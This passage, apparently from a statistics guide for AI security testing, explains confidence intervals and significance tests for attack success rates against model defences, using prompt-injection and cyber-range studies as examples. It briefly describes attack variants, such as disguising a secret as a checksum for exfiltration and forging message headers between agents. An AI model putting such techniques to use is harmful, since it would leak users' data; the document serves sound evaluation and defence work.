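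According to Kaur, a clean result on 520 prompts carries more evidence than a single failure if the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and 1.4 times as much if it is 1%. By Kaur's formulas, the two results point in opposite directions only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%, so a clean result outweighs an opposing failure only between 0.13% and 0.27%. Above that range, a single failure also favours the lower rate. For example, testers would expect about five failures in 520 prompts at a rate of 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so a single failure favours 0.5%. For 20 trials, the corresponding range is 3.5% to 6.9%. No number of clean trials can prove that an attack is impossible, though one reproducible success is enough to refute that claim.

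All these sample sizes assume nearly independent trials. Suppose a tester writes 300 prompts by filling in 30 templates ten times each, and each template has a 1% chance of working. If all ten prompts from a template succeed or fail together, the tester effectively has 30 trials, and the probability of false certification rises from 5% to 74%. Even if the correlation between prompts from the same template is only 0.1, the probability is about 12%. Kaur acknowledges the problem and recommends a design-effect correction or a model of the correlation, but applies neither to the headline figures of 299 and 2,995.

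The strength of the attack matters as well as the number of trials. In Kaur's example, an expert attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts, none eliciting harm, from a benchmark that elicits harm at a rate of 0.1% in unsafe systems and 0.05% in acceptable ones. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the expert sends. Testers can interpret an attack's failure only if they have measured its success rate on a system known to be vulnerable. In the example table, the 14 successes with no defence provide this measurement. If that row had also been 0 out of 20, testers could conclude nothing about Defence C from its zero.

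### Zeros in system cards

Kaur also reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers, dating from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none gave enough information to judge how much the trials depended on one another. Kaur discusses the 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports problem responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so a reader cannot calculate the rate per response.

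Some of Anthropic's 2026 figures include the totals needed to compute an interval. The two successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 give a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 0.01% to 0.26%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5, which gives an upper limit of 2.8%. If the trials are independent, the Fable 5.1 result is better evidence of a low rate, although its limit applies to attempts rather than scenarios.

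A rate of zero on one set of tests may not hold on another. The same article reports a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The difference was much larger for Opus 4.6, with VentureBeat reporting no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment but a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt through a graphical interface. If the 200 attempts were independent, the upper limit for the coding environment would be 1.8%.

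### Pooling ten zeros

Researchers who see no successful attacks in several test conditions may pool the results to get a smaller upper limit on the attack success rate. Rahman and Kim tested ten attack classes against GPT-4o with 20 trials each, and none succeeded, so each class has a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 16.8%. For the pooled result of 0 in 200, they report a Wilson upper limit of 1.9%, and the Clopper-Pearson limit is 1.8%.

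The pooled limit applies to the average success rate across the ten classes. If trials are independent, it remains valid even when the classes have different true rates, because for a given average, unequal rates make zero successes less likely. But the limit does not apply to each class separately. If one class had a true rate of 16.8% and the other nine had a rate of zero, the average would be 1.7%, which is within the pooled limit. An attacker who found the weak class would use only that one and succeed in 16.8% of attempts.

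The results for GPT-4o-mini show how badly a pooled limit can mislead. Nine attack classes had no successes in 20 trials each, and the tenth, which manipulates the agent's choice of tool, succeeded in all 20. If Rahman and Kim had tested only the first nine, they would have found 0 successes in 180 trials, with an upper limit of 2.0%. With the tenth class included, the pooled rate is 10%, which is not close to the observed rate in any class.

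Pooling also cannot cover attacks that nobody tried. The original version of the tool-choice attack failed in all 20 trials against GPT-4o. Rahman and Kim then disguised the same request, for example by presenting the secret as a checksum that the agent had to append. Across eight versions, including the original, the attack succeeded in 64 of 160 trials, and two versions worked every time.

Rahman and Kim saw something similar with 13 newly written attack pages, which produced no successes in 130 trials, giving a Wilson upper limit of 2.9%. On some of these pages, the field for the secret had an innocuous name, such as a request ID. When they put four such names into a page layout that had already worked, the attack succeeded in 10 of 40 trials. The 2.9% limit was correct for the 13 pages as a group, but it did not apply to the same idea in a better layout.

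### Enforced rules and model behaviour

Two defences can also both record zero successful attacks for different reasons. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two pairs of defences for an agent with tools such as bank transfers and email. One pair enforced rules outside the model. A gate blocked any high-risk action unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and a second check restricted the recipients and other details of each action. The other pair combined a warning in the model's instructions with a keyword filter.

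The enforced rules and the warning and filter each let through none of 360 attacks, so their confidence intervals are the same. The upper limit is 1.0% if the trials are independent. They may not be, because the 360 attacks came from only 30 scenarios, and the limit would then be higher. In Yin's logs, the model proposed the malicious action in 49.7% of cases with the enforced rules, which stopped it every time. With the warning and filter, the model proposed it in 23.3% of cases, mostly with the necessary details left blank, so nothing happened. The warning and filter also prevented all 20 legitimate tasks, while the enforced rules prevented none. A table that lists only attack success rates would not show these differences.

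Yin then ran both pairs on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, with 576 trials each. The enforced rules let through three attacks (0.5%), and the warning and filter let through 11 (1.9%). The two-sided p-value for the difference is 0.056, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the rules are safer. Seven rounds of adaptive attacks against the warning produced no successes, although Yin had expected it to fail under stronger attacks. The case for the enforced rules rests more on how they work. The gate reads only the platform's own records, so the wording of an attack cannot affect what it allows.

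For the same reason, Rahman and Kim describe some of their own zeros as true by construction. If a program blocks every message to an unapproved address, the secret cannot reach such an address, and running more trials adds little to what we learn from reading the rule. Trials are still useful for finding actions the rule does not cover and errors in the code. All three attacks that got past Yin's rules were password changes, which have no recipient for the gate to check. Yin also found that the gate never checked recipients in AgentDojo's email tool, because it looked for a field called "recipient" and the tool's was called "recipients".

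## Bootstrap intervals and where they fail with few trials

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, works the same way for almost any statistic, including many that have no standard interval formula, so researchers often apply it to every number in a results table. For a single success rate from 20 trials, however, resampling adds no information beyond the number of successes and trials, and the interval can be badly wrong.

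### The percentile bootstrap

The simplest version takes its limits directly from the resampled results:

1. Draw n trials at random from the n observed trials, with replacement, so that some trials appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the statistic, such as the success rate, on this resample.
3. Repeat both steps B times, where B is usually between 1,000 and 10,000.
4. Sort the B results and read off the 2.5% and 97.5% percentiles. With 1,000 resamples, these are roughly the 25th and 975th values.

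Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls the bootstrap percentile interval "quick-and-dirty" and warns that it is too short in small samples. In one example, a student timed the commercials in ten half-hours of television and found a mean of 9.21 minutes. The percentile interval is 8.38 to 9.99 minutes, while the standard t interval is about 8.2 to 10.2. The percentile interval is about a fifth narrower because it is based on the spread of the ten observations, with no correction for the chance that they understate the true spread. The t interval includes such a correction.

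### One success rate

The bootstrap interval for a single success rate can be calculated without resampling. Defence B's record has 3 successes and 17 failures. Each draw has a 3-in-20 chance of being a success, and the draws are independent, so the number of successes in a resample follows a binomial distribution with 20 trials and a success probability of 15%. In a spreadsheet, BINOM.INV(20, 0.15, 0.025) returns 0 and BINOM.INV(20, 0.15, 0.975) returns 6, so the interval is 0% to 30%.

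The lower limit is 0% because 3.9% of resamples contain no successes, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at its lower end. But a true rate of 0% could not have produced three successes, so the interval includes an impossible value. This happens whenever nine or more trials produce one, two or three successes.

Defence C's record contains only failures, so every resample does too. All the resampled rates are 0%, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

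| Successes in 20 trials | Percentile bootstrap | Normal approximation | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (no defence) | 50% to 90% | 49.9% to 90.1% | 45.7% to 88.1% |
| 7 (Defence A) | 15% to 55% | 14.1% to 55.9% | 15.4% to 59.2% |
| 3 (Defence B) | 0% to 30% | −0.6% to 30.6% | 3.2% to 37.9% |
| 0 (Defence C) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.8% |

The bootstrap limits are close to those of the normal approximation, rounded to the nearest possible multiple of 5%. Both methods calculate the spread as if the observed rate were the true one. The bootstrap never gives a negative limit, so its intervals look more sensible, but its upper limits for low counts are just as unreliable.

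The zero-width interval limits coverage, as it does for the normal approximation. With 20 trials and a true rate of 5%, 36% of experiments produce no successes, so coverage cannot exceed 64%. At a true rate of 1%, the limit is 18%. In general, coverage cannot exceed 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n trials and a true rate p, so a 95% interval needs at least 59 trials before it can reach its stated coverage at a rate of 5%, and at least 299 at a rate of 1%.

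### Why more resamples do not help

The number of resamples affects only the random error of the simulation. With 1,000 resamples, the upper limit for Defence B is 35% in roughly a quarter of runs and 30% in nearly all the others. With 10,000 it is almost always 30%, and a million would give the same result, because 30% is the 97.5th percentile of the binomial distribution with the observed rate. Only more trials can give information about whether the observed rate is close to the true one.

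Widening the percentiles does not solve the problem either. Hesterberg describes an expanded percentile interval that corrects for the narrowness seen in the television example. With 20 observations, it uses roughly the 1.6% and 98.4% percentiles. Defence B's interval becomes 0% to 35%, which has a better upper limit, but Defence C's remains 0% to 0%.

### The BCa and pseudo-count versions

The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, keeps the same resamples but chooses different percentiles. For a 95% interval, these are

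Φ(z₀ + (z₀ ± 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ ± 1.96)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the minus sign gives the lower limit and the plus sign gives the upper one. The bias term z₀ depends on the share of resampled results that fall below the observed result. The acceleration term a measures skewness, which the program estimates by leaving out one observation at a time. If both terms are zero, the formula returns the ordinary 2.5% and 97.5% percentiles.

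For a single rate, a equals (1 − 2p̂) / (6√(np̂(1 − p̂))), or 0.073 for Defence B. The bias term depends on how a program counts ties, and about 24% of resamples tie with the observed result of three successes. If the program counts only the resamples below three, their share is 40% and the interval is 0% to 30%, the same as before. Adding half the ties raises the share to 53% and changes the interval to 5% to 35%, close to the Wilson interval of 5.2% to 36.0%. Two researchers could therefore report different BCa intervals for the same 20 trials without realising why.

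BCa cannot improve the interval for Defence C. Because the data don't vary, the acceleration formula divides zero by zero, and every percentile of the resampled rates that BCa could use is 0%.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, compared several intervals in simulations with 10 to 250 observations and true rates from 50% to 95%. For a single rate, a true value of 95% is equivalent to an attack success rate of 5% with successes and failures swapped. At a true rate of 95%, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage, and its coverage dropped sharply at some sample sizes. The BCa bootstrap raised coverage overall, but problems remained when the sample was small and the rate extreme.

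Anglin proposes adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. By direct calculation, this pseudo-count bootstrap gives Defence B an interval of 4.5% to 36.4% and Defence C an interval of 0% to 13.6%. In Anglin's simulations, its coverage was consistently at or above 95%, and its intervals were no wider than BCa's. But the lowest rate tested was equivalent to 5%, and the upper limit for Defence C is well below Clopper-Pearson's 16.8%. If the true rate were 14%, 4.9% of experiments would produce no successes, and their upper limit of 13.6% would be too low. For a single rate, Anglin prefers Agresti and Coull's method, which makes a similar adjustment to the normal approximation and needs no resampling.

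### Coverage in simulated benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random from 0% to 100% and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each size, 80,000 in total. For every dataset they calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, then counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. They used 10,000 resamples for the bootstrap and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds. The standard errors of the coverage figures were around 0.1 percentage points or less.

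The normal approximation and the bootstrap both fell well short of their stated coverage in the smaller benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Both methods also gave wider intervals than other methods needed for the same coverage. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to the stated coverage at all sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide and covered the true rate more often than stated. The differences shrank as the number of questions grew.

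Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate, and favour Bayesian methods for comparing two models and for scores that are not simple averages. They do not name a sample size above which the normal approximation becomes safe, because that size depends on the setting and is hard to know in advance. The calculations take at most a fraction of a second, so computing time is no reason to choose a worse method.

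The problem also appears in real results. On a benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, the normal approximation gave some models intervals that extended below 0% or above 100%, and gave others intervals of zero width. On a 15-question mathematics competition, some bootstrap intervals also had zero width.

These coverage figures are averages over all possible success rates, and a well-defended system has a rate near zero. When every true rate is equally likely, every success count from 0 to n is equally likely too. A share 2/(n + 1) of the datasets then consists entirely of successes or entirely of failures, and the bootstrap interval for these has zero width. This limits the bootstrap's average coverage, but the limit at a single low rate is much tighter:

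| Trials | Highest possible coverage, averaged over all rates | At a true rate of 5% | At a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 94% | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 99% | 63% |

With 30 trials, average coverage could in principle be as high as 94% even though a tester whose defence lets through 1% of attacks would get an interval containing the true rate at most 26% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations with the true rate fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, using 3,000 datasets for each, and found much the same pattern as with other non-uniform sets of rates. The 95% case corresponds to an attack success rate of 5%, so these simulations did not test the 1% rate that a strong defence might achieve.

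The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend excludes rates very close to zero, because it always leaves 2.5% of the probability below its lower limit. For Defence C, it runs from 0.12% to 16.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the interval would miss it however many attacks succeeded. This error overstates the attack success rate, so it is less dangerous than an interval of 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval avoids it, running from 0% to 16.1% for the same result.

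### Bootstrap intervals in security papers

*AttackEval* sends 25 prompts from each of ten attack categories through three increasingly strict filters and calculates each bootstrap interval from 200 resamples. The strictest filter let through 12% of the role-impersonation prompts, which is 3 of 25. With unlimited resamples, the percentile interval would be 0% to 24%. With 200, the upper limit would be 28% in roughly four runs out of ten, so it can differ by one prompt depending on the random seed alone. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 2.5% to 31.2%.

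The same paper reports a 100% success rate for every category when there is no defence. A bootstrap interval of 100% to 100% is correct here, but only because *AttackEval* counts a prompt as successful if it gets past the filter, whether or not the model then obeys it. With no filter, every prompt succeeds. The paper's 97.6% success rate for combining obfuscation with emotional manipulation comes from a formula, not from trials. The formula treats the two attacks as independent, which gives 86.6%, and then adds a "synergy bonus" of about 11 percentage points. Resampling the 25 prompts in each category cannot show whether that bonus is real.

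Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails, models that classify requests as safe or unsafe, on 1,445 prompts. Young describes the bootstrap as giving "robust interval estimates even for accuracy values near 0 or 1". The overall results do not test this claim, because the accuracies range from 38.0% to 85.3%. For the best guardrail, the bootstrap interval of 83.4% to 87.1% matches the Wilson interval to one decimal place. With so many prompts and a rate well away from 0 and 1, almost any method would give an adequate interval.

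The claim fails in the smaller categories. Young's set includes 28 harmful requests written as corporate business tasks, on which the guardrails had a combined error rate of 96.8%. That figure fits 244 errors in 252 verdicts, or nine guardrails with 28 prompts each. The combined rates for the ten-prompt categories also fit nine guardrails and not ten. The best guardrail caught 25% of the requests, which accounts for seven of the eight correct verdicts, so at least seven of the other eight guardrails must have caught none. A percentile bootstrap would give each of these a detection rate of 0% to 0%, whereas the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 12.3%. Even the full set of 1,445 prompts is too small at very low error rates. A guardrail with a true error rate of 0.1% would make no errors in 24% of such tests, and the bootstrap interval would then be 0% to 0%.

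*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) notes that a bootstrap over all-zero data gives an interval of zero width, which does not establish zero risk. It uses exact upper limits instead, such as 0.369% for no successes in 998 independent trials. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, gives the same warning about resampling whole test cases, because the interval shrinks to a point when every case has the same result, however uncertain the true rate may be.

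*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, reports no severity score or interval for a detector that missed fewer than ten attacks. It does not apply this minimum to the miss rate, so a detector with no misses would still get a zero-width bootstrap interval for that rate.

### Non-linear scores, averages and paired differences

The bootstrap is more useful when the result is not a single binary rate. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests models that control robots, uses Wilson intervals for success and violation rates, and the bootstrap with 10,000 resamples for continuous measures such as the mean peak contact force. The force measurements often form two clusters, one for successful attempts and one for failures, and resampling preserves that shape without requiring a formula for it.

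Researchers also often summarise classifiers such as injection detectors with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are truly attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags). Because F1 is not a simple proportion, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas do not apply, but the bootstrap can recompute the score on every resample. The resulting intervals can still be unreliable with small samples. In Anglin's simulations with 30 to 100 texts, 10% of them in the class of interest, the percentile bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 90%. Adding one artificial observation to each of the four combinations of true and predicted class raised coverage to about 95% in almost every case. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value too rarely, and they recommend a Bayesian version.

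Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation*, bootstrap a score for how early a model refuses to cooperate with a fraudster in a four-round conversation. A refusal in the first round scores 1, a refusal in the fourth scores 0.25, and no refusal scores 0. Over 80 conversations, models averaged 0.847 when they saw only the text and 0.978 when they also saw how accounts and messages were connected. The bootstrap interval for the improvement, calculated from the 80 paired differences, runs from 0.066 to 0.206. The 80 pairs come from at most 40 fraud cases, each tested on two models, so treating them as independent probably makes the interval too narrow.

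The paper describes its bootstrap intervals as conservative compared with a normal approximation, but its figures suggest otherwise. The text-only model wrongly refused 29 of 80 harmless conversations. The printed bootstrap interval for that rate is 26.3% to 46.3%, which is narrower than the 25.7% to 46.8% given by the normal approximation.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough use of the bootstrap. Its benchmark covers "task tampering", in which an attack corrupts the task an agent is already doing instead of giving it a new one. For example, a buyer's evidence in a refund dispute might cite a false policy to inflate the payment. The benchmark has 1,433 attacks across 90 cases. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack once on each of five models, without a defence and with each of seven defences.

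Zhang and colleagues' main result for each defence is the attack success rate averaged over the five models. No simple binomial formula fits this average, because the models face the same attacks and the number of attacks varies between cases. They therefore resample the 90 cases 10,000 times. Whenever a case is drawn, all its attacks and all five models' results are included, which preserves the tendency of related attacks to succeed or fail together. For each resample, they recompute each model's rate and average the five rates. Without a defence, the average is 17.0%, with an interval of 13.3% to 21.1%. Treating all 7,165 runs as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about 16.2% to 17.9%.

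They use the same resampled cases for every defence, so they can also calculate intervals for paired differences:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Change from no defence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% (13.3% to 21.1%) | |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% (12.0% to 19.4%) | −1.4 (−2.3 to −0.6) |
| Progent | 15.4% (11.5% to 19.6%) | −1.6 (−4.0 to +0.6) |
| DRIFT, isolation only | 6.6% (4.8% to 8.5%) | −10.4 (−13.3 to −7.8) |

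Spotlighting marks the boundaries of outside text so that the model can recognise it. Its interval overlaps heavily with the interval for no defence, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero. Both rates come from the same cases, so a resample with many easy cases raises them together, and their difference varies much less than either rate. If the rates came from unrelated sets of cases, the uncertainty in the difference would be about ±5.4 percentage points instead of less than ±1. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call, has a slightly larger average effect, but that effect varies more between cases and its interval includes zero.

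The paired intervals also support the paper's main finding about DRIFT, which detects and removes injected text. With DRIFT in place, attacks that gave the agent direct instructions succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.1% for attacks that made false claims about the current situation. The difference is 9.7 percentage points, with an interval of 5.9 to 14.0. Every resample averages over the same five models, so the intervals do not describe how a sixth model would behave.

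Even with this careful design, the bootstrap is uninformative for a cell with no successes. Against CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each piece of data came from, attacks combining several kinds of false claim succeeded in none of 90 cases on DeepSeek V3.1. Resampling those cases would give an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 4.0%. Intervals for differences have the same problem. In the example table, a bootstrap comparison of no defence with Defence C would put the reduction in attack success at 50 to 90 percentage points. This is the same as the interval for no defence, because the attack success rate against Defence C is 0% in every resample.

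## Testing whether two success rates differ

Someone choosing between two defences needs to know whether their success rates really differ. The safer method is to test the two rates against each other and calculate a confidence interval for the difference. Comparing the rates' separate intervals by eye is unreliable, and so is checking which defences differ significantly from no defence.

### Overlapping intervals

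Two success rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. The Clopper-Pearson interval for Defence A (7 successes in 20 trials) runs from 15.4% to 59.2%, and the interval for Defence C (0 in 20) runs from 0% to 16.8%. These intervals overlap between 15.4% and 16.8%, but a direct test comparing the two rates gives a p-value of 0.0083, which is strong evidence of a difference.

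If both defences had a true rate of 16%, both experiments would have produced unusual results. At that rate, the probability of seven or more successes in 20 trials is 3.0%, and the probability of no successes is 3.1%. The probability of both is about 0.09%. Each interval allows for one unusual result, but equal rates would require two, in opposite directions.

The same point holds in larger samples. Suppose both observed rates have a standard error of s. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the rates are 3.92s apart (2 × 1.96s). The standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s, so a gap of only 2.77s is significant at the 5% level. Waiting for the intervals to separate therefore amounts to requiring a p-value below about 0.006. Nathaniel Schenker and Jane Gentleman made this argument in 2001 and warned that judging by overlap misses real differences more often than the standard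 test does.

When the intervals from two independent experiments do not overlap, as with no defence and Defence B, a reader can safely conclude that the rates differ. Overlapping intervals do not show whether the rates differ. For example, Defence A's interval overlaps with those of both B and C, but the p-value is 0.27 for A and B and 0.0083 for A and C.

### Fisher's exact test by hand

Ronald Fisher's exact test, from the 1930s, compares two success rates without a normal approximation. With no defence, 14 of 20 attacks succeeded, and with Defence A, 7 of 20 did, for a total of 21 successes in 40 trials. If the defence has no effect, the successes are equally likely to fall on any 21 of the 40 trials. The test calculates the probability that at least 14 of them would then fall in the group with no defence.

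There are C(40, 21) ways to choose which trials succeed, or about 131.3 billion. The number of ways that put exactly x successes in the first group and the other 21 − x in the second is C(20, x) · C(20, 21 − x). Dividing one by the other gives the probability of each split:

| Successes with no defence | Successes with Defence A | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 2.289% |
| 15 | 6 | 0.458% |
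| 16 | 5 | 0.057% |
| 17 or more | 4 or fewer | 0.004% |

The total is 2.81%. A two-sided test also counts splits that are just as lopsided in the other direction. The groups are the same size, so this doubles the total and the p-value is 0.056. (With groups of unequal size the two tails differ, and the usual rule is to add up every split that is no more probable than the observed one.)

The calculation is shorter when one defence has zero successes. Defences A and C have seven successes between them, all with A. If the two success rates were equal, the probability of that split would be C(20, 7)/C(40, 7), or 0.42%, which doubles to 0.83% for a two-sided test.

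### Why Fisher's test is conservative

At a threshold of 0.05, Fisher's test usually produces false positives less than 5% of the time, because only a few splits are possible for a given total. For example, if two groups of 20 trials have 21 successes in total, a split of 14 and 7 has a p-value of 0.056 and the next, 15 and 6, has a p-value of 0.010. The difference is therefore significant only at 15 and 6 or a more uneven split, which happens by chance 1% of the time. Averaged over all possible totals, two groups of this size produce a false positive in 2.0% of experiments if both have a true rate of 50%, and in 0.2% if both have a true rate of 5%. Because the test is this strict, it misses more real differences.

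In 1945, George Barnard proposed an alternative to Fisher's exact test that does not hold the total number of successes fixed. Two groups of 20 trials have 441 possible results, since each group can have 0 to 20 successes. For any true rate shared by both groups, the test adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. The shared rate is unknown, so the p-value is the largest sum that any rate produces. Most software ranks how extreme the results are by the difference in rates divided by its standard error. R. D. Boschloo's 1970 version ranks them by their Fisher p-value, so its final p-value is never higher than Fisher's.

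Both methods give a p-value of 0.038 when comparing no defence with Defence A, and the worst case is a shared success rate of 50%. Neither method moves any of the other five pairs in the table across the 0.05 threshold.

Fisher objected that experiments with a different total number of successes are irrelevant to judging the one that took place, and Barnard later withdrew his test. Many statisticians still prefer Barnard's test or Boschloo's, and both suit security testing well because the tester fixes the number of trials in each group but doesn't control the total number of successes. Boschloo's test is probably the best default for independent groups of this size. But researchers have to choose the test before they see the results, because switching to Boschloo's after Fisher's test gives p = 0.056 would give them a second chance of getting a significant result by luck.

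### An interval for the difference

A p-value does not show how much a defence helps. Robert Newcombe's interval for the difference between two independent rates, published in 1998, needs only the two Wilson intervals. If the observed rates are p₁ and p₂ and their Wilson limits are l₁, u₁, l₂ and u₂, the limits for the difference are

lower: (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper: (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

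The lower limit comes from the case where the higher rate is overstated and the lower rate understated. The formula takes the square root of the sum of the two squared distances, instead of adding the distances directly, because both errors are unlikely to be large at once. For no defence and Defence A, the Wilson intervals are 48.1% to 85.5% and 18.1% to 56.7%. The lower limit is 35 − √(21.9² + 21.7²), or 4.2 percentage points, and the upper limit is 35 + √(15.5² + 16.9²), or 57.9.

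| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | Newcombe 95% interval | Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence and C | 70 | 42.8 to 85.5 | 0.0000033 |
| No defence and B | 55 | 24.6 to 73.3 | 0.0011 |
| A and C | 35 | 11.7 to 56.7 | 0.0083 |
| No defence and A | 35 | 4.2 to 57.9 | 0.056 |
| B and C | 15 | −3.8 to 36.0 | 0.23 |
| A and B | 20 | −7.0 to 43.8 | 0.27 |

These p-values take each comparison alone, with no Bonferroni correction for making six of them.

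A difference of 35 points has a Fisher p-value of 0.0083 between A and C but 0.056 between no defence and A, because success counts vary less when the true rate is near zero. For no defence and A, Newcombe's interval excludes zero even though the p-value is above 0.05. Like Wilson's interval, it is designed for coverage close to 95% on average, so it is less conservative than Fisher's test, and here it agrees with Barnard's and Boschloo's tests. Defence A probably helps, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to very large.

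In the last row, the data fit a true 44-point advantage for B about as well as a 7-point advantage for A, so the p-value of 0.27 does not show that A and B are equally good.

The textbook interval for a difference is unsuitable here. Bowyer and colleagues give its standard error as √(S₁²/n₁ + S₂²/n₂), where S₁² and S₂² are the variances observed in the two groups. They found that such intervals also fail in small samples when comparing two models. For the difference between no defence and Defence C, the formula gives an interval of 49.9 to 90.1 points, which leaves out the uncertainty about C, as the bootstrap does.

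### "Significant" against "not significant"

In Fisher's test with a threshold of 0.05, Defence B differs significantly from no defence and Defence A does not. The direct comparison between A and B has a p-value of 0.27, so these results do not establish that B is the better defence. A difference of a few successes in 20 trials can put two defences on opposite sides of the threshold.

In one experiment in Han's study of messages between agents, the target agent held two memories of earlier tasks like the attack, one that had succeeded and one that had failed. Han counted how often the agent's model went along with at least part of the attack. For one combination of agent and warning label, this happened in 11 of 20 runs with no memories, 16 of 20 with the successful task stored first, and 18 of 20 with the failed task stored first. Fisher's test against the runs with no memories gives p =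 0.18 for the first order and p = 0.031 for the second, so only the second difference is significant at the 0.05 level. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that order matters, because comparing the two orders with each other gives p = 0.66. Han avoids the mistake by treating groups of 20 as descriptive only and testing the order directly on pooled runs, where it made no detectable difference (p = 0.87).

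A claim that one factor changes the effect of another needs a test of the interaction, meaning the difference in that effect between conditions. Han gave agents either a weak label, which stated only that a message came from another agent, or a strong one, which also warned that the message was untrusted. The attacker sometimes forged a header to make the message appear to come from the user. On Claude Code, forging raised the rate at which the model went along from 13% to 52% under the strong label (p < 0.001) and from 42% to 49% under the weak label (p = 0.39). These two p-values cannot show that forging has a larger effect under the strong label, because neither tests the difference between the 39-point and 7-point increases.

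Han fitted a logistic model to all 1,200 runs. This type of model describes how each factor multiplies the odds of success. The interaction odds ratio was 2.10 (interval 1.11 to 3.98, p = 0.022). Forging therefore weakened the strong label's benefit, though the interval is consistent with either a small or a large change.

### Two models on a cyber range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack on cyber ranges, simulated networks that models try to break into. An attempt can take many hours, so each model usually gets about ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI results from May 2026 on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

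One model succeeded twice as often as the other, but Fisher's p-value is 0.37. The Newcombe interval for the difference runs from −12 to 60 percentage points, so the results do not establish which model was more capable on this range. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, an earlier AISI report gave a different figure for GPT-5.5, 2 of 10, which would lower the p-value to 0.17.

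In the latest results, the test range no longer separates the best models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The p-value for the difference between the two success rates is 1, and the interval for that difference runs from −24 to 26 percentage points. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would leave the p-value at 1.

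A few trials are enough to show a difference when the two success rates are very far apart. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy. Even if it had made only two attempts, comparing them with 12 successes in 12 attempts would give a p-value of 0.011.

Success rates also leave out time and cost, which could distinguish the two Astra models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A test on individual run times would probably detect a difference that a test on success counts cannot.

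None of these comparisons measures the danger to a real company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists conditions on Zero Energy that favoured the models, including disabled model safeguards, no security team responding to the attack, and a router error that gave the models more access than AISI intended.

### Pairing the same attacks

Fisher's, Barnard's and Boschloo's tests assume two independent groups of trials. But testers often run the same attacks with and without a defence, which produces paired results. Only the discordant pairs, where the attack succeeds in one configuration and fails in the other, provide evidence about which configuration is safer.

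McNemar's exact test uses only the discordant pairs, where the attack succeeded with the defence or without it, but not both. If the defence makes no difference, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. Suppose b attacks succeeded only without the defence and c succeeded only with it, with b larger than c. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of c or fewer heads in b + c tosses.

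Suppose that the testers in the running example had used the same 20 attacks for no defence and for Defence A. The counts of 14 and 7 show that b exceeds c by 7, but they do not determine either number:

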